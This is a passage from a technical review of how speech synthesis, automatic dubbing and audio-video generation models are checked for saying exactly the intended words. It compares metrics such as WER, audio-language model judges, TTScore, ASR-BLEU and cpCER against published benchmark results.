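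On complex pronunciation, the open models had win rates of only 1.6% to 10.6%. They misread decimals and dropped digits. The only system above 50% was the baseline model itself with extra instructions, at 52.4%. All the systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. In a separate experiment, the baseline model's win rate rose from 51.7% to 76.7% when GPT-4.1-mini first wrote the texts out in words, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in verbalisation.

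A win rate does not measure fidelity. When a verbaliser spelled out "SQL" as three letters, which is a correct reading, the judge preferred the baseline's "sequel". If both recordings drop the same digit, the judge may call a tie. Win rates can also rank systems differently from WER. On the same difficult texts, Aura-2 had a higher win rate than ElevenLabs (33.8% against 14.5%) despite a higher WER (54.5% against 31.4%). The many figures and symbols make WER unreliable here, but the judge may also have rewarded pleasant delivery over correct words. Checking the recordings against the texts would show whether it did.

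The evidence in *EmergentTTS-Eval* that its judge agrees with people comes from eight participants, who compared 512 pairs of recordings from eight systems and the baseline. When the eight systems were ranked by win rate, the participants' ranking and Gemini 2.5 Pro's had a Spearman correlation of 0.905, where 1 means the same order. This is poor evidence that a verdict on any single clip is right, because Qwen 2.5 Omni reached 0.881 as a judge even though its verdicts were close to random, with win rates between 41% and 51% for every system. Once a judge has made over a thousand comparisons, a slight preference in the right direction is enough to put eight systems in roughly the right order. The correlation also concerns overall preference, not wording. The paper reports that judges occasionally described pronunciation errors that the recordings didn't contain.

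### When the judge has the text

People who know what a blurred word should be tend to hear that word. This expectation bias is a risk whenever listeners follow the text as they listen, and a model given the reference text may also report the expected word regardless of the sound. Blind transcription, in which the listener or model has only the audio, avoids this problem, but it allows guesses from context and raises false alarms that someone with the text could easily dismiss. In *SpeechSplice* (2026), which presents a way to control how a speech model pronounces words, listeners heard the intended reading in some clips where the recogniser had written a similar-sounding word.

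In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges follow false information. They gave six models a recording with a wrong label for the speaker's emotion or language and asked for the correct label. Gemini 3 Flash, which Bogavelli and colleagues use as their judge, repeated the wrong emotion 58% to 85% of the time, depending on where the label appeared in the prompt, but never repeated the wrong language.

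The likely reason is how well the model can identify each property from the sound. Without any label, Gemini 3 Flash identified the emotion correctly in 47% of the recordings and the language in all of them. But Audio Flamingo 3, which identified the language correctly 99% of the time without a label, still repeated a wrong language 89% of the time when the label appeared as a hint in the grading instructions.

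The experiment didn't test wording, so it applies here only by analogy. A judge would probably notice a clearly spoken "Rome" where the text has "Paris". The reference text is more likely to decide the verdict when the sound is ambiguous, as with a "fifteen" whose ending isn't pronounced clearly. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) likewise found that Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox mostly followed the text when it disagreed with the speech, in most of the eight languages tested.

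But having the text can also help. Bamgbose and colleagues gave their recordings with planted sound errors to four audio-language judges, with and without the text. The table shows how strongly the verdicts of the best judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, correlated with the linguists' verdicts on whether the sounds were right.

| What the judge had to do | With the text | Without the text |
|---|---|---|
| Rate naturalness | 0.41 | −0.09 |
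| Give one overall rating based on ten criteria | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Rate each of the ten criteria | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Rate only the accuracy of the sounds | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The text improved the result under all four sets of instructions, which makes sense because a judge needs the intended word before it can mark "seeb" as wrong. But even the best correlation, 0.51, is modest. Half the clips had an error, so it corresponds to correct verdicts on at most 76% of them, and guessing would get 50%. The planted errors may also be easier to detect than the ones that matter most here, since "seeb" isn't an English word, whereas "fifty" fits the sentence as well as "fifteen" does.

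Two of the other judges, Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio 2 Mini, gave nearly every clip full marks when they had to rate the ten criteria separately, so even a flawed voice could score well with them. A tester should therefore include some clips with known errors in every run to check that the judge marks them down.

The best way to check verbatim fidelity is probably to have one model transcribe the audio without the text, have a program compare the transcript with the reference, and then have a person or a judge with the text examine the differences. The expected words then can't influence the transcription, though the model may still guess words from context.

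A tester can also measure expectation bias without making new audio, by changing the reference text. If people have confirmed that a recording says "fifteen", the tester gives the judge a text with "fifty" and asks whether it matches the recording. The share of altered texts that the judge accepts is an estimate of how often it would miss such a substitution. The same test works on human checkers. The estimate may be too low for blurred speech, because the confirmed recordings are likely to be clear.

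### Scoring speech tokens against the text

TTScore, from Ulgen and colleagues, scores speech without a transcript or a judge. Its intelligibility score, TTScore-int, measures how well the sounds in a recording fit the text. A program converts the text into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. HuBERT, a neural network trained on unlabelled speech, processes the recording, and a clustering step turns its output into a sequence of content tokens, each belonging to one of 50 or 500 types. Another network, trained on 960 hours of human audiobook recordings, then estimates how probable each token is, given the phonemes and all the earlier tokens.

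The score is the average log-probability of the tokens:

TTScore-int = (1/T) Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, x)

Here x is the sequence of phonemes, cᵢ is the i-th content token and T is the number of tokens. The score would be 0 if the network predicted every token with certainty, and it becomes more negative as the sounds fit the text less well.

On single SOMOS clips, the best-performing version of TTScore-int had a correlation of 0.53 with WER and 0.43 with listeners' ratings, while the correlation between WER and the ratings was 0.32. Ulgen and colleagues regard the closer match with ratings as an advantage, but it may be a drawback for measuring verbatim fidelity. The listeners rated overall quality, so the score may match their ratings better because it reacts to accent, noise and rhythm as well as words. Results on VoiceMOS, which includes older systems, support this concern. One comparison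 model that never used the text had a correlation of 0.57 with the ratings there, compared with 0.42 for the same version of TTScore-int. Agreement with opinion scores therefore does not prove that a measure detects wrong words, and the paper has no dictation results to test this directly.

Averaging over the whole clip also hides small errors. HuBERT produces about 50 tokens per second, so a four-second instruction has about 200. Suppose the network normally gives each token a probability of 50%, for a score of −0.69. If the voice says "fifty" instead of "fifteen", perhaps ten tokens change. If their probability falls to 5%, the score drops to −0.81. A correct reading in a slightly unusual accent, with a probability of 44% for every token, scores −0.82. The wrong dose then gets a better score than the accent. (These probabilities are invented.)

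The score also doesn't show what the wrong word was. A tester could look at the individual probabilities to find where the audio stops fitting the text, but a low value may come from a pause, a noise or an unusual pronunciation. Even when a word is wrong, the low value shows only that the sounds were unexpected, so the tester still needs a transcript or a listener to find out that the voice said "fifty". TTScore-int is better suited to sorting a large batch of clips so that people can listen to the worst ones first.

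### What each method detects, misses and costs

| Method | Detects | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation of ordinary text | Wrong words that listeners hear, including plausible ones | Words that listeners guess from context | About 25 hours of listening for 1,000 sentences and three listeners |
| Dictation of semantically unpredictable sentences | Unclear sounds, with little help from context | Misread figures and dates | Similar |
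| Listening with the text | Added, missing and replaced words, and misread figures | Blurred words that the listener expects | Less time than dictation, because nobody has to type |
| Opinion scores from listeners | Unnatural or badly garbled speech | Fluent wrong words | Several ratings per clip |
| Predicted opinion scores | Noise and glitches | Nearly all errors in wording | Very little computing |
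| Audio-language judge with the text | Wrong codes and amounts, and some wrong sounds | An unknown share of errors, probably more when the sound is unclear | One model call per clip or conversation, plus human checks of a sample |
| Judge that compares two recordings | Which voice handles difficult text better overall | Errors that both recordings share, and the number of errors | About $50 per system for 1,645 texts with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
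| TTScore-int | Clips whose sounds fit the text badly | Short substitutions, and which word was wrong | Little computing, but each new language needs its own trained predictor |

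## Dubbing: checking speech against a translated script

The script for a dub into another language is a translation, so it may contain errors before it is spoken. A full check therefore compares the original speech with the script to measure translation accuracy, the script with the spoken dub to measure verbatim fidelity, and the dub with the picture to measure synchronisation (how well the speech fits the speaker's lip movements and the time available).

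Suppose a doctor in a Spanish video says "No debe conducir después de tomar el jarabe", which means "You should not drive after taking the syrup". Here are two invented English dubs:

| | Dub A | Dub B |
|---|---|---|
| Script | You should drive after taking the syrup | You should not drive after taking the syrup |
| What the voice says | You should drive after taking the syrup | You should drive after taking the syrup |
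| WER against the script | 0% | 12.5% |
| Source of the error | Translation | Speech |

Viewers hear the same dangerous advice in both. Dub A has perfect verbatim fidelity, so no recogniser, listener or judge that works only from the English script can find its error. Someone has to compare the script with the original Spanish. A round-trip test can catch the error in dub B, and generating the line again may fix it, but regenerating dub A from the same script would repeat the mistake.

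### Why timing affects the wording

Dubbing researchers use the term isochrony for speech that starts and stops when the on-screen speaker's mouth does. If the original Spanish line lasts 3 seconds and the English translation takes 3.6 seconds to read naturally, the dubbed speech can be 20% faster, run on after the mouth has closed, or use fewer words.

Professionals seem to prefer matching the original's timing by changing the words rather than the speaking rate. *Dubbing in Practice* (2022), a large study of human dubs, found high isochrony (speech timed to match the original) but no sign that the actors changed their speaking rate to achieve it. It recommends that automatic systems not rely on speaking rate either.

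*Jointly Optimizing Translations and Speech Timing to Improve Isochrony in Automatic Dubbing* (2023) found that translations with as many characters as the original fit the timing no better than ordinary translations. The paper's own model predicts the words and their durations together, so it can trade off translation quality and timing.

Timing constraints can also add words to a translation. The model in *Improving Isochronous Machine Translation with Target Factors and Auxiliary Counters* (2023) uses counters to track how much output is still due. It fairly often repeated a word at the end of a segment, probably because the translation was complete but the counters required more output. This sounds like the repetitions that speech models produce when they stop advancing through the text. But if the repeated word is in the script, the speech model read it correctly and the error is in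 the translation.

### Where systems can rewrite a line

In *Length Aware Speech Translation for Video Dubbing* (2025), Chadha, Subramanian and colleagues adjust the wording for length during translation and don't change it afterwards. Their model turns Spanish or Korean speech into English text, writing short, normal and long versions in a single pass. A duration model then predicts how long the chosen voice would take to say each version, without generating audio, and the system keeps the version closest in length to the original speech.

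In one example from Chadha and colleagues, the ordinary translation was "Every player can only speak once and for all", which would have taken about 1.3 times as long as the original. Their system chose "Each player can only speak once", at 0.93 times the original length. They describe the change as removing redundancy, but "once and for all" doesn't mean the same as "once", and a reader would need the Spanish to know which is right. In another example, the system filled time by expanding "financial, personal, and business support" to "financial support, personal support, and business support".

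A tester therefore needs the version of the translation that the system chose. If a voice reads the shorter sentence about the players perfectly, its WER against the ordinary translation is still 44%, because the two texts differ by four edits and the ordinary translation has nine words.

The method raised the share of dubbed lines within 20% of the right length from 49% to 57% for Spanish and from 62% to 74% for Korean. Many lines would still need a change of speed or further rewriting.

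*PS-TTS* can change the text at two points after translation. It first checks that the translation's predicted length is within about a third of a second of the original and that its similarity to the source sentence, measured with an embedding model, is at least 0.75. If either check fails, GPT-4o paraphrases the translation, for up to 60 rounds. If no version passes both checks, the system keeps the most similar one, even if its length is wrong.

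GPT-4o then writes 60 more versions, and the system picks the one whose vowels best match those of the original, because vowels largely determine the visible shape of the mouth. Translations that were already the right length also go through this step. One variant also scores meaning but gives the vowel match four times as much weight.

For Korean-to-English dubbing, the average similarity to the source fell from 0.765 for the first translation to 0.679 after the vowel search, or 0.682 with the variant that accounts for meaning. Both are below the 0.75 minimum that the system required earlier. Even that minimum gives little protection, since Frias found that embedding similarity barely changes when a negation is lost or a quantity is changed.

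The benefit for lip synchronisation was small. On Korean film clips dubbed into English, the variant that considers meaning reduced a standard measure of the mismatch between lips and sound from 10.90 to 10.56. The original films scored 8.28, so the rewriting closed about an eighth of the gap. Professional voice actors scored 11.12, worse than the synthetic voice without rewriting. *Dubbing in Practice* also found little lip synchronisation in human dubs and concluded that research on it is of marginal use at best. Changing an accurate translation to match vowels therefore rarely seems worthwhile.

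Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *X-Dubbing*, build the constraints into the translator. It receives the original speech with the start and end time of each stretch, and writes a script with pause markers. A second model speaks the script in exactly the time available, guided by the video. To train the translator, the researchers generated several scripts for each line, had the second model speak them, and favoured those with a suitable speaking rate, good translation quality and good lip synchronisation. They rejected scripts with the wrong number of pauses. None of these criteria measures whether the voice said the words in the script, so a script could be favoured even if the voice garbled it.

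### When the client supplies the script

Some clients have a script that a lawyer, doctor or editor has already approved. They need a system that takes this text as input and never rewrites it without permission. If a line runs too long, the system should report by how much, so the client can choose between faster speech, a small overrun and new wording that the same people approve.

The client should also receive the exact text that the system passed to the voice. A program can compare this text with the approved script and find every rewritten line without using audio or a speech recogniser. This check takes little compute, and it leaves only errors in the speech for the round-trip test to find.

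*InstructDubber* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this than the systems above. A language model processes the clip and writes instructions about speaking rate and emotion. Another component uses them to predict the duration of each speech sound, and the system scales these durations to match the video's length. No step changes the script. The scaling can still make a long line too fast to follow, and Choi and colleagues warn that a fixed script can lead to unnatural speaking rates.

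InstructDubber measures content by transcribing the dubbed speech with Whisper and comparing the transcript with the script, which is the right comparison for verbatim fidelity. The table gives the results for test clips from the same collection as the training clips.

| Collection | InstructDubber | Original recordings |
|---|---|---|
| V2C-Animation (animated films) | 9.27% | 25.55% |
| GRID (speakers performing set sentences) | 17.81% | 22.41% |
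| Chem (a chemistry teacher's lessons) | 8.86% | 3.85% |

As on Seed-TTS-Eval, an error rate below the human one doesn't show that the system reads the script more accurately. The animated films are probably hard to transcribe because of shouting, character voices and background sound. The chemistry lessons are a better comparison because the recogniser transcribes the original speech accurately, and there the dub's error rate is more than twice the original's. The WER also depends on the training material, rising to 38.53% when the researchers trained the system on the chemistry lessons and tested it on GRID.

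These tests use scripts in the language of the original recording, so they don't measure translation accuracy.

### ASR-BLEU

Researchers who translate and dub in one system often report ASR-BLEU instead. A recogniser transcribes the dub, and a program compares the transcript with a reference translation, usually one written by a person. The comparison uses BLEU, an old measure of machine translation that counts shared words and phrases:

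BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the transcript's words that also appear in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. B, a penalty for short output, is 1 if the transcript has at least as many words as the reference and e^(1 − r/t) otherwise, where r and t are the word counts of the reference and the transcript.

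Both dubs in the opening example say "You should drive after taking the syrup", while the reference is "You should not drive after taking the syrup". All seven words in the dubs appear in the reference, as do five of the six word pairs, three of the five triples and two of the four sequences of four. The product of these shares is 0.25, its fourth root is 0.707, and B is 0.867, so the score is 61.3. ASR-BLEU gives both dubs this score because it doesn't use the script, so the score doesn't show whether an error came from the translation or the speech.

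It can also prefer a dangerous dub to a correct one. "You should not drive once you have taken the syrup" is a good translation, but it shares fewer phrases with the reference and scores only 31.2. (Researchers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before calculating BLEU, which makes the score more stable but doesn't remove this problem.)

Choi and colleagues tested X-Dubbing on French talks with English translations, using Whisper as the recogniser. The last three rows of the table show alternatives they built from the same pretrained translation and speech models.

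| System | ASR-BLEU |
|---|---|
| X-Dubbing | 42.34 |
| SeamlessExpressive | 38.44 |
| Hibiki | 37.35 |
| AV2AV (speech only) | 33.53 |
| Dub-S2ST | 23.69 |
| Plain translation, then speech | 41.93 |
| Best of eight translations for lips and meaning | 41.35 |
| Best of eight paraphrases for lips and meaning | 26.81 |

X-Dubbing's lead of almost nine points over AV2AV could come from better translations, clearer speech or phrasing closer to the reference. Most of the lead probably doesn't come from the new dubbing method, because the plain combination of the same models scores only 0.4 points lower. The difference between these two was much larger when fifteen people rated how well the speech matched the lips and timing in 12 clips. They gave X-Dubbing 4.01 out of 5 and the plain combination 3.13.

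The paraphrases lowered ASR-BLEU by 15 points. They may have lost part of the meaning or expressed it correctly in other words. A bilingual reader could tell which by comparing the paraphrases with the French.

Choi and colleagues also report a WER against the script, but they calculate it separately for each stretch of speech, using only the audio within that stretch's time slot. A word spoken correctly but too late counts as an error, so this WER reflects timing as well as wording. It was 13.97% for a version of the system without the final training stage and 19.23% when the voice model had no information about pauses. Transcribing the whole clip and comparing it with the whole script would measure the wording more cleanly.

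Earlier work had found problems with ASR-BLEU. *A Textless Metric for Speech-to-Speech Comparison* (2022) reported that ASR-BLEU is a poor substitute for BLEU on the actual text when scoring single sentences, even with a large Whisper model, and a worse one with a small model. In *Assessing Evaluation Metrics for Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2021), BLEU correlated with people's ratings at only 0.1 to 0.2. A version based on shared characters agreed better with the ratings in every language tested, but most measures failed for dialects, where recognition errors distorted the scores.

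### Good lip synchronisation with the wrong words

Lee, Oh and Han (2026), in *Watch Your Speech*, generate speech for silent videos of people talking. The user supplies no script. A lip-reading model guesses the words, and the speech model uses both the guess and the video. The researchers measured synchronisation with LSE-C, the confidence of a neural network that the sound matches the mouth, where higher is better. These are results for clips from BBC broadcasts:

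| Speech | WER | LSE-C |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 1.5% | 6.98 |
| LipVoicer, an earlier system | 18.9% | 6.55 |
| Watch Your Speech | 20.1% | 7.50 |
| Watch Your Speech, given the correct text | 10.0% | 7.49 |
| Watch Your Speech, trained on lip-read text | 40.9% | 7.70 |
| CosyVoice, with lip-read text and no video | 29.4% | 3.71 |

LipVoicer had a slightly lower WER than Watch Your Speech but worse synchronisation. The pattern was the same on a second collection, of TED talks. Lee and colleagues suggest that LipVoicer disturbs the timing by correcting the words during generation.

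The version trained on lip-read text has the best synchronisation in the table and the most wrong words. This is possible because different sounds can look the same. The lips close the same way for "b", "m" and "p", so a voice that says "mat" where the speaker said "bat" can still match the picture. Watch Your Speech gets a higher LSE-C score than the original recordings, which should already be in sync, so small gains at the top of the scale may mean nothing.

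Supplying the correct text halved the WER and left synchronisation almost unchanged, so about half of the measured errors came from the lip-read text. For a dubbing client who supplies a script, the relevant WER is 10.0%, which is still far above the 1.5% for the original recordings.

### Which automatic measures agree with people

*Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 automatic measures with people's ratings of dubbed dialogue, podcasts and medical conversations. The comparison covered four translation systems, along with human versions where these existed.

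COMET, a model trained on people's judgments of translations, was the best predictor across all three uses. On transcripts of the speech, its scores had an average correlation of 0.82 with the ratings. ASR-BLEU was not among the top ten of the 46 measures. For dubbing, measures of timing and intonation did best, with correlations of about 0.91. Predicted opinion scores had almost no correlation with the ratings or a negative one, and one tended to be higher for dubs that conveyed the original emotion less well.

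Each of these correlations is based on only four or five systems. With five, a measure that swaps two neighbours in the ranking still gets a correlation of 0.9. The correlations are useful for choosing between systems but don't show that a measure can find a bad line. None of the dubbing questions were about whether the voice had followed its script. People preferred the official human dub in all 50 clips and gave it an average of 4.97 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for the best machine system.

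Koudounas and colleagues score the translated text and the transcript of the speech separately. If the text scores well and the transcript badly, the speech model is the likely cause. But the difference between the two scores doesn't measure fidelity reliably. For one system that translates into English text and then speaks it, the text scored 0.861 on COMET and the transcript scored 0.878. Reading a translation aloud can't improve it, so the higher score probably comes from the speech recogniser correcting errors or from differences in spelling and punctuation.

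The paper defines WER as a comparison between the transcript and the reference translation, but the researchers probably compared the transcript with the system's own text. The four systems the paper examines in detail have word accuracies of 93% to 98% for translation into English, and independent translations of a sentence rarely share that many words. The difference matters to anyone who reuses the figure, because a comparison with the reference would measure translation errors and harmless differences in wording as well as how faithfully the speech follows the system's text.

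For the medical conversations, people also judged whether terms, doses, symptoms and instructions were correct, and whether they would trust the system in a real consultation. No automatic measure reliably predicted either judgement in both translation directions.

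## Video models that generate their own speech

Unlike a dubbing system, which receives a script and finished footage, an audio-video model receives only a scene description that contains the lines, so it must first identify which words to speak.

Suppose the clinic asks a video model for a short film with this prompt: "A bright clinic reception in winter, with soft piano music and a telephone ringing. The receptionist looks up from her screen and says: Nine fifteen. An elderly patient says: Thank you. The receptionist says: See you then." The characters should speak only the seven words of dialogue.

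### Why this is harder than text-to-speech

The format for marking spoken lines in a prompt differs between models. Google recommends a colon and no quotation marks for Veo, while *Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning* (Ma, Lang and colleagues, 2026) puts the lines in quotation marks. Sending identical prompts to several models may therefore partly test whether each model recognises the format.

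The rest of the prompt can also affect the speech. *AVGen-Bench* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2026) lists speech in Spanish instead of English among the errors video models make, and illustrates these errors with a prompt for a superhero trailer. That prompt asks for a release date in Spanish on the screen, so the language of the on-screen text may have carried over into the speech.

Training data is another source of error. *MOVA* (Yu, Chen et al., 2026) describes an open model that turns a starting image and a prompt into a video with sound. To caption the training clips, one model transcribed the speech, others described the picture and the remaining sounds, and a language model merged the results into a paragraph that quotes the speech as dialogue. If the transcription model gets a word wrong or the language model rewords a line, the caption no longer matches the audio, and the video model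 is trained on the mismatch.

A text-to-speech model can make a longer recording for a longer text, but a video model usually has to fit the lines into a fixed time. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Veo 3.1 made 8-second clips (its maximum), Sora 2 made 12-second clips, and most other models made 10-second clips. The radio news paragraphs described earlier were read at about two and a half words per second, and at that pace 20 words fit in 8 seconds. A model given 30 words must rush or leave some out. Counting the words before generation keeps a tester from blaming the voice when the line was too long for the clip.

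MOVA's training clips all last 8.05 seconds. Yu and colleagues start each clip at a point that doesn't cut into ongoing speech, but some clips still end mid-sentence. In one published example, a narrator breaks off after "Now we only have to". Training on these clips may make the model more likely to end its own videos mid-sentence.

Video models may have to generate other sounds along with speech. In *AVGen-Bench*, 88% of prompts include sound effects, and even the best models tend to leave something out when a prompt asks for music, footsteps and speech at once. Background sound also makes the speech harder to check, because Whisper invents words most often when there is music or noise.

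### When another model rewrites the prompt

Some systems have a language model rewrite the prompt before generation. Yu and colleagues report that in MOVA, a vision-language model first describes the starting image, including its style, camera work, visible objects and any written text, which it must copy exactly. A large language model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro then combines this description with the user's prompt into a longer text that resembles the training captions. The paper describes no similar rule for copying spoken lines exactly.

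Developers do this because people prefer the resulting videos. In pairwise votes, the 720p version of MOVA was rated 1,025 with the rewriter and 983 without it, so voters would choose the version with the rewriter about 56% of the time. Other systems also have official methods for refining prompts, which Yu and colleagues used when they asked people to compare MOVA with those systems.

A rewriter could change "Nine fifteen" to "Your appointment is at a quarter past nine". As with a rewritten dubbing script, the tester then needs the exact text the model received. If a service doesn't return that text, a wrong word in the video could come from either the rewriter or the voice.

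### Exact lines and implied speech

In April 2026, Zhou and colleagues published results for 12 systems on 235 prompts for advertisements, film trailers, cooking lessons, chemistry experiments and other everyday uses. About 44% of the prompts, or roughly 103, involve speech. Whisper transcribes each clip, with a voice detector to filter out noise, and Gemini 3 Flash checks the transcript against the prompt.

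The check follows one of two rules. If the prompt gives the exact dialogue, the transcript must match it word for word. If the prompt only implies speech, as with "two male voices trade urgent lines", Gemini judges whether the words make sense in the scene or are gibberish. These are the scores out of 100 for most of the systems, along with their scores for text that appears in the picture:

| System | Speech | On-screen text |
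|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Quality | 96.1 | 76.5 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 94.5 | 75.1 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 93.5 | 38.3 |
| Kling 2.6 | 89.6 | 14.5 |
| Wan 2.6 | 89.3 | 77.0 |
| Sora 2 | 88.6 | 74.8 |
| LTX-2 | 87.1 | 24.8 |
| MOVA, with starting images from NanoBanana2 | 82.5 | 68.3 |
| Ovi | 76.5 | 41.4 |
| Wan 2.2, with sound from HunyuanVideo-Foley | 53.4 | 48.5 |

The speech score combines the results of both rules, so it doesn't measure verbatim fidelity alone. If half the speech prompts contained exact lines, a score of 96 could be the average of 100 for implied speech and 92 for exact lines. Zhou and colleagues don't publish the two results separately.

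The score also isn't a percentage of correct words. The system in the last row gets 53.4 even though it makes a silent video and then adds sound with a model designed for sound effects. Yu and colleagues report that a similar combination, Wan 2.1 with MMAudio, can't produce intelligible speech at all.

In their written analysis, which is more informative about exact lines, Zhou and colleagues report that even capable models often omit words or cut sentences short when the prompt contains long or complex dialogue. Open models such as Ovi and LTX-2 frequently produce gibberish when the prompt implies speech without giving the words. The analysis doesn't include error rates by length of line, so the results don't show how many words a user can safely request.

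To validate the score, ten raters compared pairs of videos on 85 tasks, with the required lines displayed on the screen. The automatic scores correlated with their votes (0.83), and the raters agreed closely (kappa 0.93). However, the raters were choosing the better video, a method the researchers justify partly by saying it is easy to decide which voice sounds more natural. The result supports using the score to compare systems, but it doesn't show how often the automatic check misses a changed word.

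The score hardly changed when the same Veo 3.1 Fast videos were checked three times, ranging from 94.46 to 94.51. But this tests only the scoring, and the score for a new set of videos from the same prompts could differ much more.

### Newer models and differences between languages

Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRef-Compass*, tested a newer group of models in July 2026. Each prompt comes with reference images of people, objects or places that should appear in the video. About 70% of the prompts include speech, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores how accurately the characters say the requested words:

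| Score | What the video contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | All the requested speech, accurate and in the right language |
| 4 | Small omissions or slight paraphrases that keep the meaning |
| 3 | Speech that is partly missing or inaccurate but keeps most of the key information |
| 2 | Speech with large parts missing or wrong, or a correct English translation of a Chinese line |
| 1 | No speech, unrelated speech, or speech in the wrong language in other cases |

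This rubric comes fairly close to measuring verbatim fidelity, but it is lenient about small changes, since a paraphrase loses only one point. The average also doesn't show how serious the errors are. Gemini-Omni's 4.72 could mean that 28% of its videos had a slight paraphrase or that 7% had no correct speech, with the rest perfect in either case.

Zhang and colleagues also report "strict accuracy" for each language, which is presumably the share of videos with full marks.

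| System | Mean score | Strict accuracy, English | Strict accuracy, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 4.86 | 90.6% | 97.6% |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | 4.85 | 89.9% | 100.0% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 4.79 | 93.5% | 91.2% |
| Gemini-Omni | 4.72 | 98.1% | 76.7% |
| Wan 2.7 | 4.41 | 82.6% | 84.0% |
| Vidu Q3-Mix | 4.28 | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Average strict accuracy across all six systems is almost the same in English (87.8%) and Chinese (88.0%), but Gemini-Omni's accuracy differs greatly between the two languages. It is the most accurate system in English and the second least accurate in Chinese. A company that chose it based on an English test could get errors in nearly a quarter of its Chinese videos.

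The models also make different kinds of errors. Kling and HappyHorse mostly make mild mistakes in English, such as adding a word or repeating a phrase. Seedance sometimes speaks the wrong language or adds speech that isn't in the prompt. Gemini-Omni's Chinese errors include replaced words, missing or unintelligible speech and, more seriously, reversed meanings.

These comparisons have some weaknesses. Content filters blocked some videos, so the results cover 245 of the 300 main prompts for Gemini-Omni and 282 for Seedance. Some of the researchers work for Kling, whose model has the highest mean score, and Google makes both Gemini-Omni and the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four people compared pairs of videos to validate the benchmark, but the published correlation of 0.96 combines speech with visual instructions, sound effects and the order of events, so it is weak evidence of how reliably the judge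 notices a wrong word.

For another 50 prompts, the user also supplied a video and a voice recording as references. Kling's mean speech score on these prompts was 4.56, and Seedance's was 4.00. The extra references may make the models less likely to say the requested words, although these prompts may also be harder.

The judge doesn't check who speaks each line. If the patient in the clinic film says "Nine fifteen" and the receptionist says "Thank you", the video still gets full marks for its speech. Zhang and colleagues score speaker errors separately, but skip any clip where the judge can't reliably identify the speaker.

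### Lines in the wrong voice

Yu and colleagues use an error rate that covers both the words and the division of lines between voices. Its full name is the concatenated minimum-permutation character error rate, or cpCER. A program first performs diarization, which means sorting the speech in a recording by voice, and transcribes what each voice says. The calculation then joins all the lines of each character into one text, does the same for each voice, and tries every way of pairing characters with voices. It keeps the pairing with the fewest errors:

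cpCER = min over π of [ Σₖ d(Rₖ, H_π(k)) ] / Σₖ |Rₖ|

Rₖ is the joined text for character k, and π is one way of pairing the characters with the voices. H_π(k) is the transcript of the voice paired with character k, d is the number of character edits, and |Rₖ| is the number of characters in Rₖ. The program has to try different pairings because diarization only gives the voices labels such as "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", and doesn't identify which voice is the receptionist's.

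In the clinic film, the receptionist's joined text is "nine fifteen see you then", which has 21 letters, and the patient's is "thank you", which has 8. The table compares cpCER with the ordinary character error rate (CER), which doesn't depend on which voice says each word.

| What happens in the film | CER | cpCER |
|---|---|---|
| The receptionist says "nine fifty" | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Nobody says "Thank you" | 27.6% | 27.6% |
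| The receptionist's voice also says "Thank you" | 0% | 55.2% |
| The two characters exchange all their lines | 0% | 0% |

A line spoken in the wrong voice counts as 8 missing letters for the patient and 8 extra letters for the receptionist, so it adds twice as many errors as leaving the line out.

As the last row shows, the measure misses the error when the characters swap all their lines, because the calculation pairs each voice with the other character. It also ignores the order of lines between speakers, so the patient could say "Thank you" before hearing the time. Finding these errors requires someone to watch the video, or a program that connects each voice to a face.

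The table below gives results for dialogues with several speakers. LSE-C, the lip synchronisation measure from the previous section, comes from a separate set of clips, and a higher LSE-C is better. The next part explains the guidance settings.

| System | cpCER | LSE-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ovi | 0.436 | 6.38 |
| LTX-2 | 0.220 | 6.11 |
| MOVA 360p | 0.177 | 6.28 |
| MOVA 360p, guidance 3.0 | 0.188 | 7.77 |
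| MOVA 360p, guidance 4.0 | 0.264 | 7.89 |
| MOVA 720p | 0.149 | 6.59 |
| MOVA 720p, guidance 3.5 | 0.218 | 7.45 |

MOVA's best error rate, 0.149, is about a third lower than LTX-2's and about two-thirds lower than Ovi's, but it is still high for anyone who needs exact wording. It could mean that 15% of the characters are wrong or missing, or that about 7% are in the wrong voice.

Yu and colleagues attribute Ovi's high rate to speech that doesn't match the right character. The rate alone isn't enough to show this, because garbled words also raise it, and Zhou and colleagues found that Ovi often produces gibberish. An ordinary CER for the same clips would help separate the two problems.

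The size of MOVA's lead is also uncertain. The test must include fewer than 132 dialogues, because the full set of 132 prompts also covers sports, games, films and other scenes. The same group made the program that separates and transcribes the voices. Yu and colleagues give no cpCER for real conversations, so it is unclear how many errors come from the program.

### Better lip synchronisation can cost words

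MOVA has one network for video and a smaller one for audio, with connections that let them exchange information. At each step of generation, the user can strengthen the influence of these connections, the text, or both. The method compares the model's predictions with and without each influence and exaggerates the difference:

v = v₀ + s_B (v_B − v₀) + s_T (v_BT − v_B)

Here v₀ is the prediction made without the text or the connections, v_B is made with only the connections, and v_BT is made with both. The settings s_B and s_T control how strongly the connections and the text, respectively, influence the result. At s_B = 1, the connections have their normal influence.

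Raising s_B makes the sound and picture fit each other more closely but gives the text relatively less influence. For the 360p model, raising it from 1 to 4 improved LSE-C from 6.28 to 7.89 but worsened cpCER from 0.177 to 0.264. Viewers might notice the better lip movements and miss the changed words. A program that predicts listeners' ratings of speech quality also gave lower scores at higher settings.

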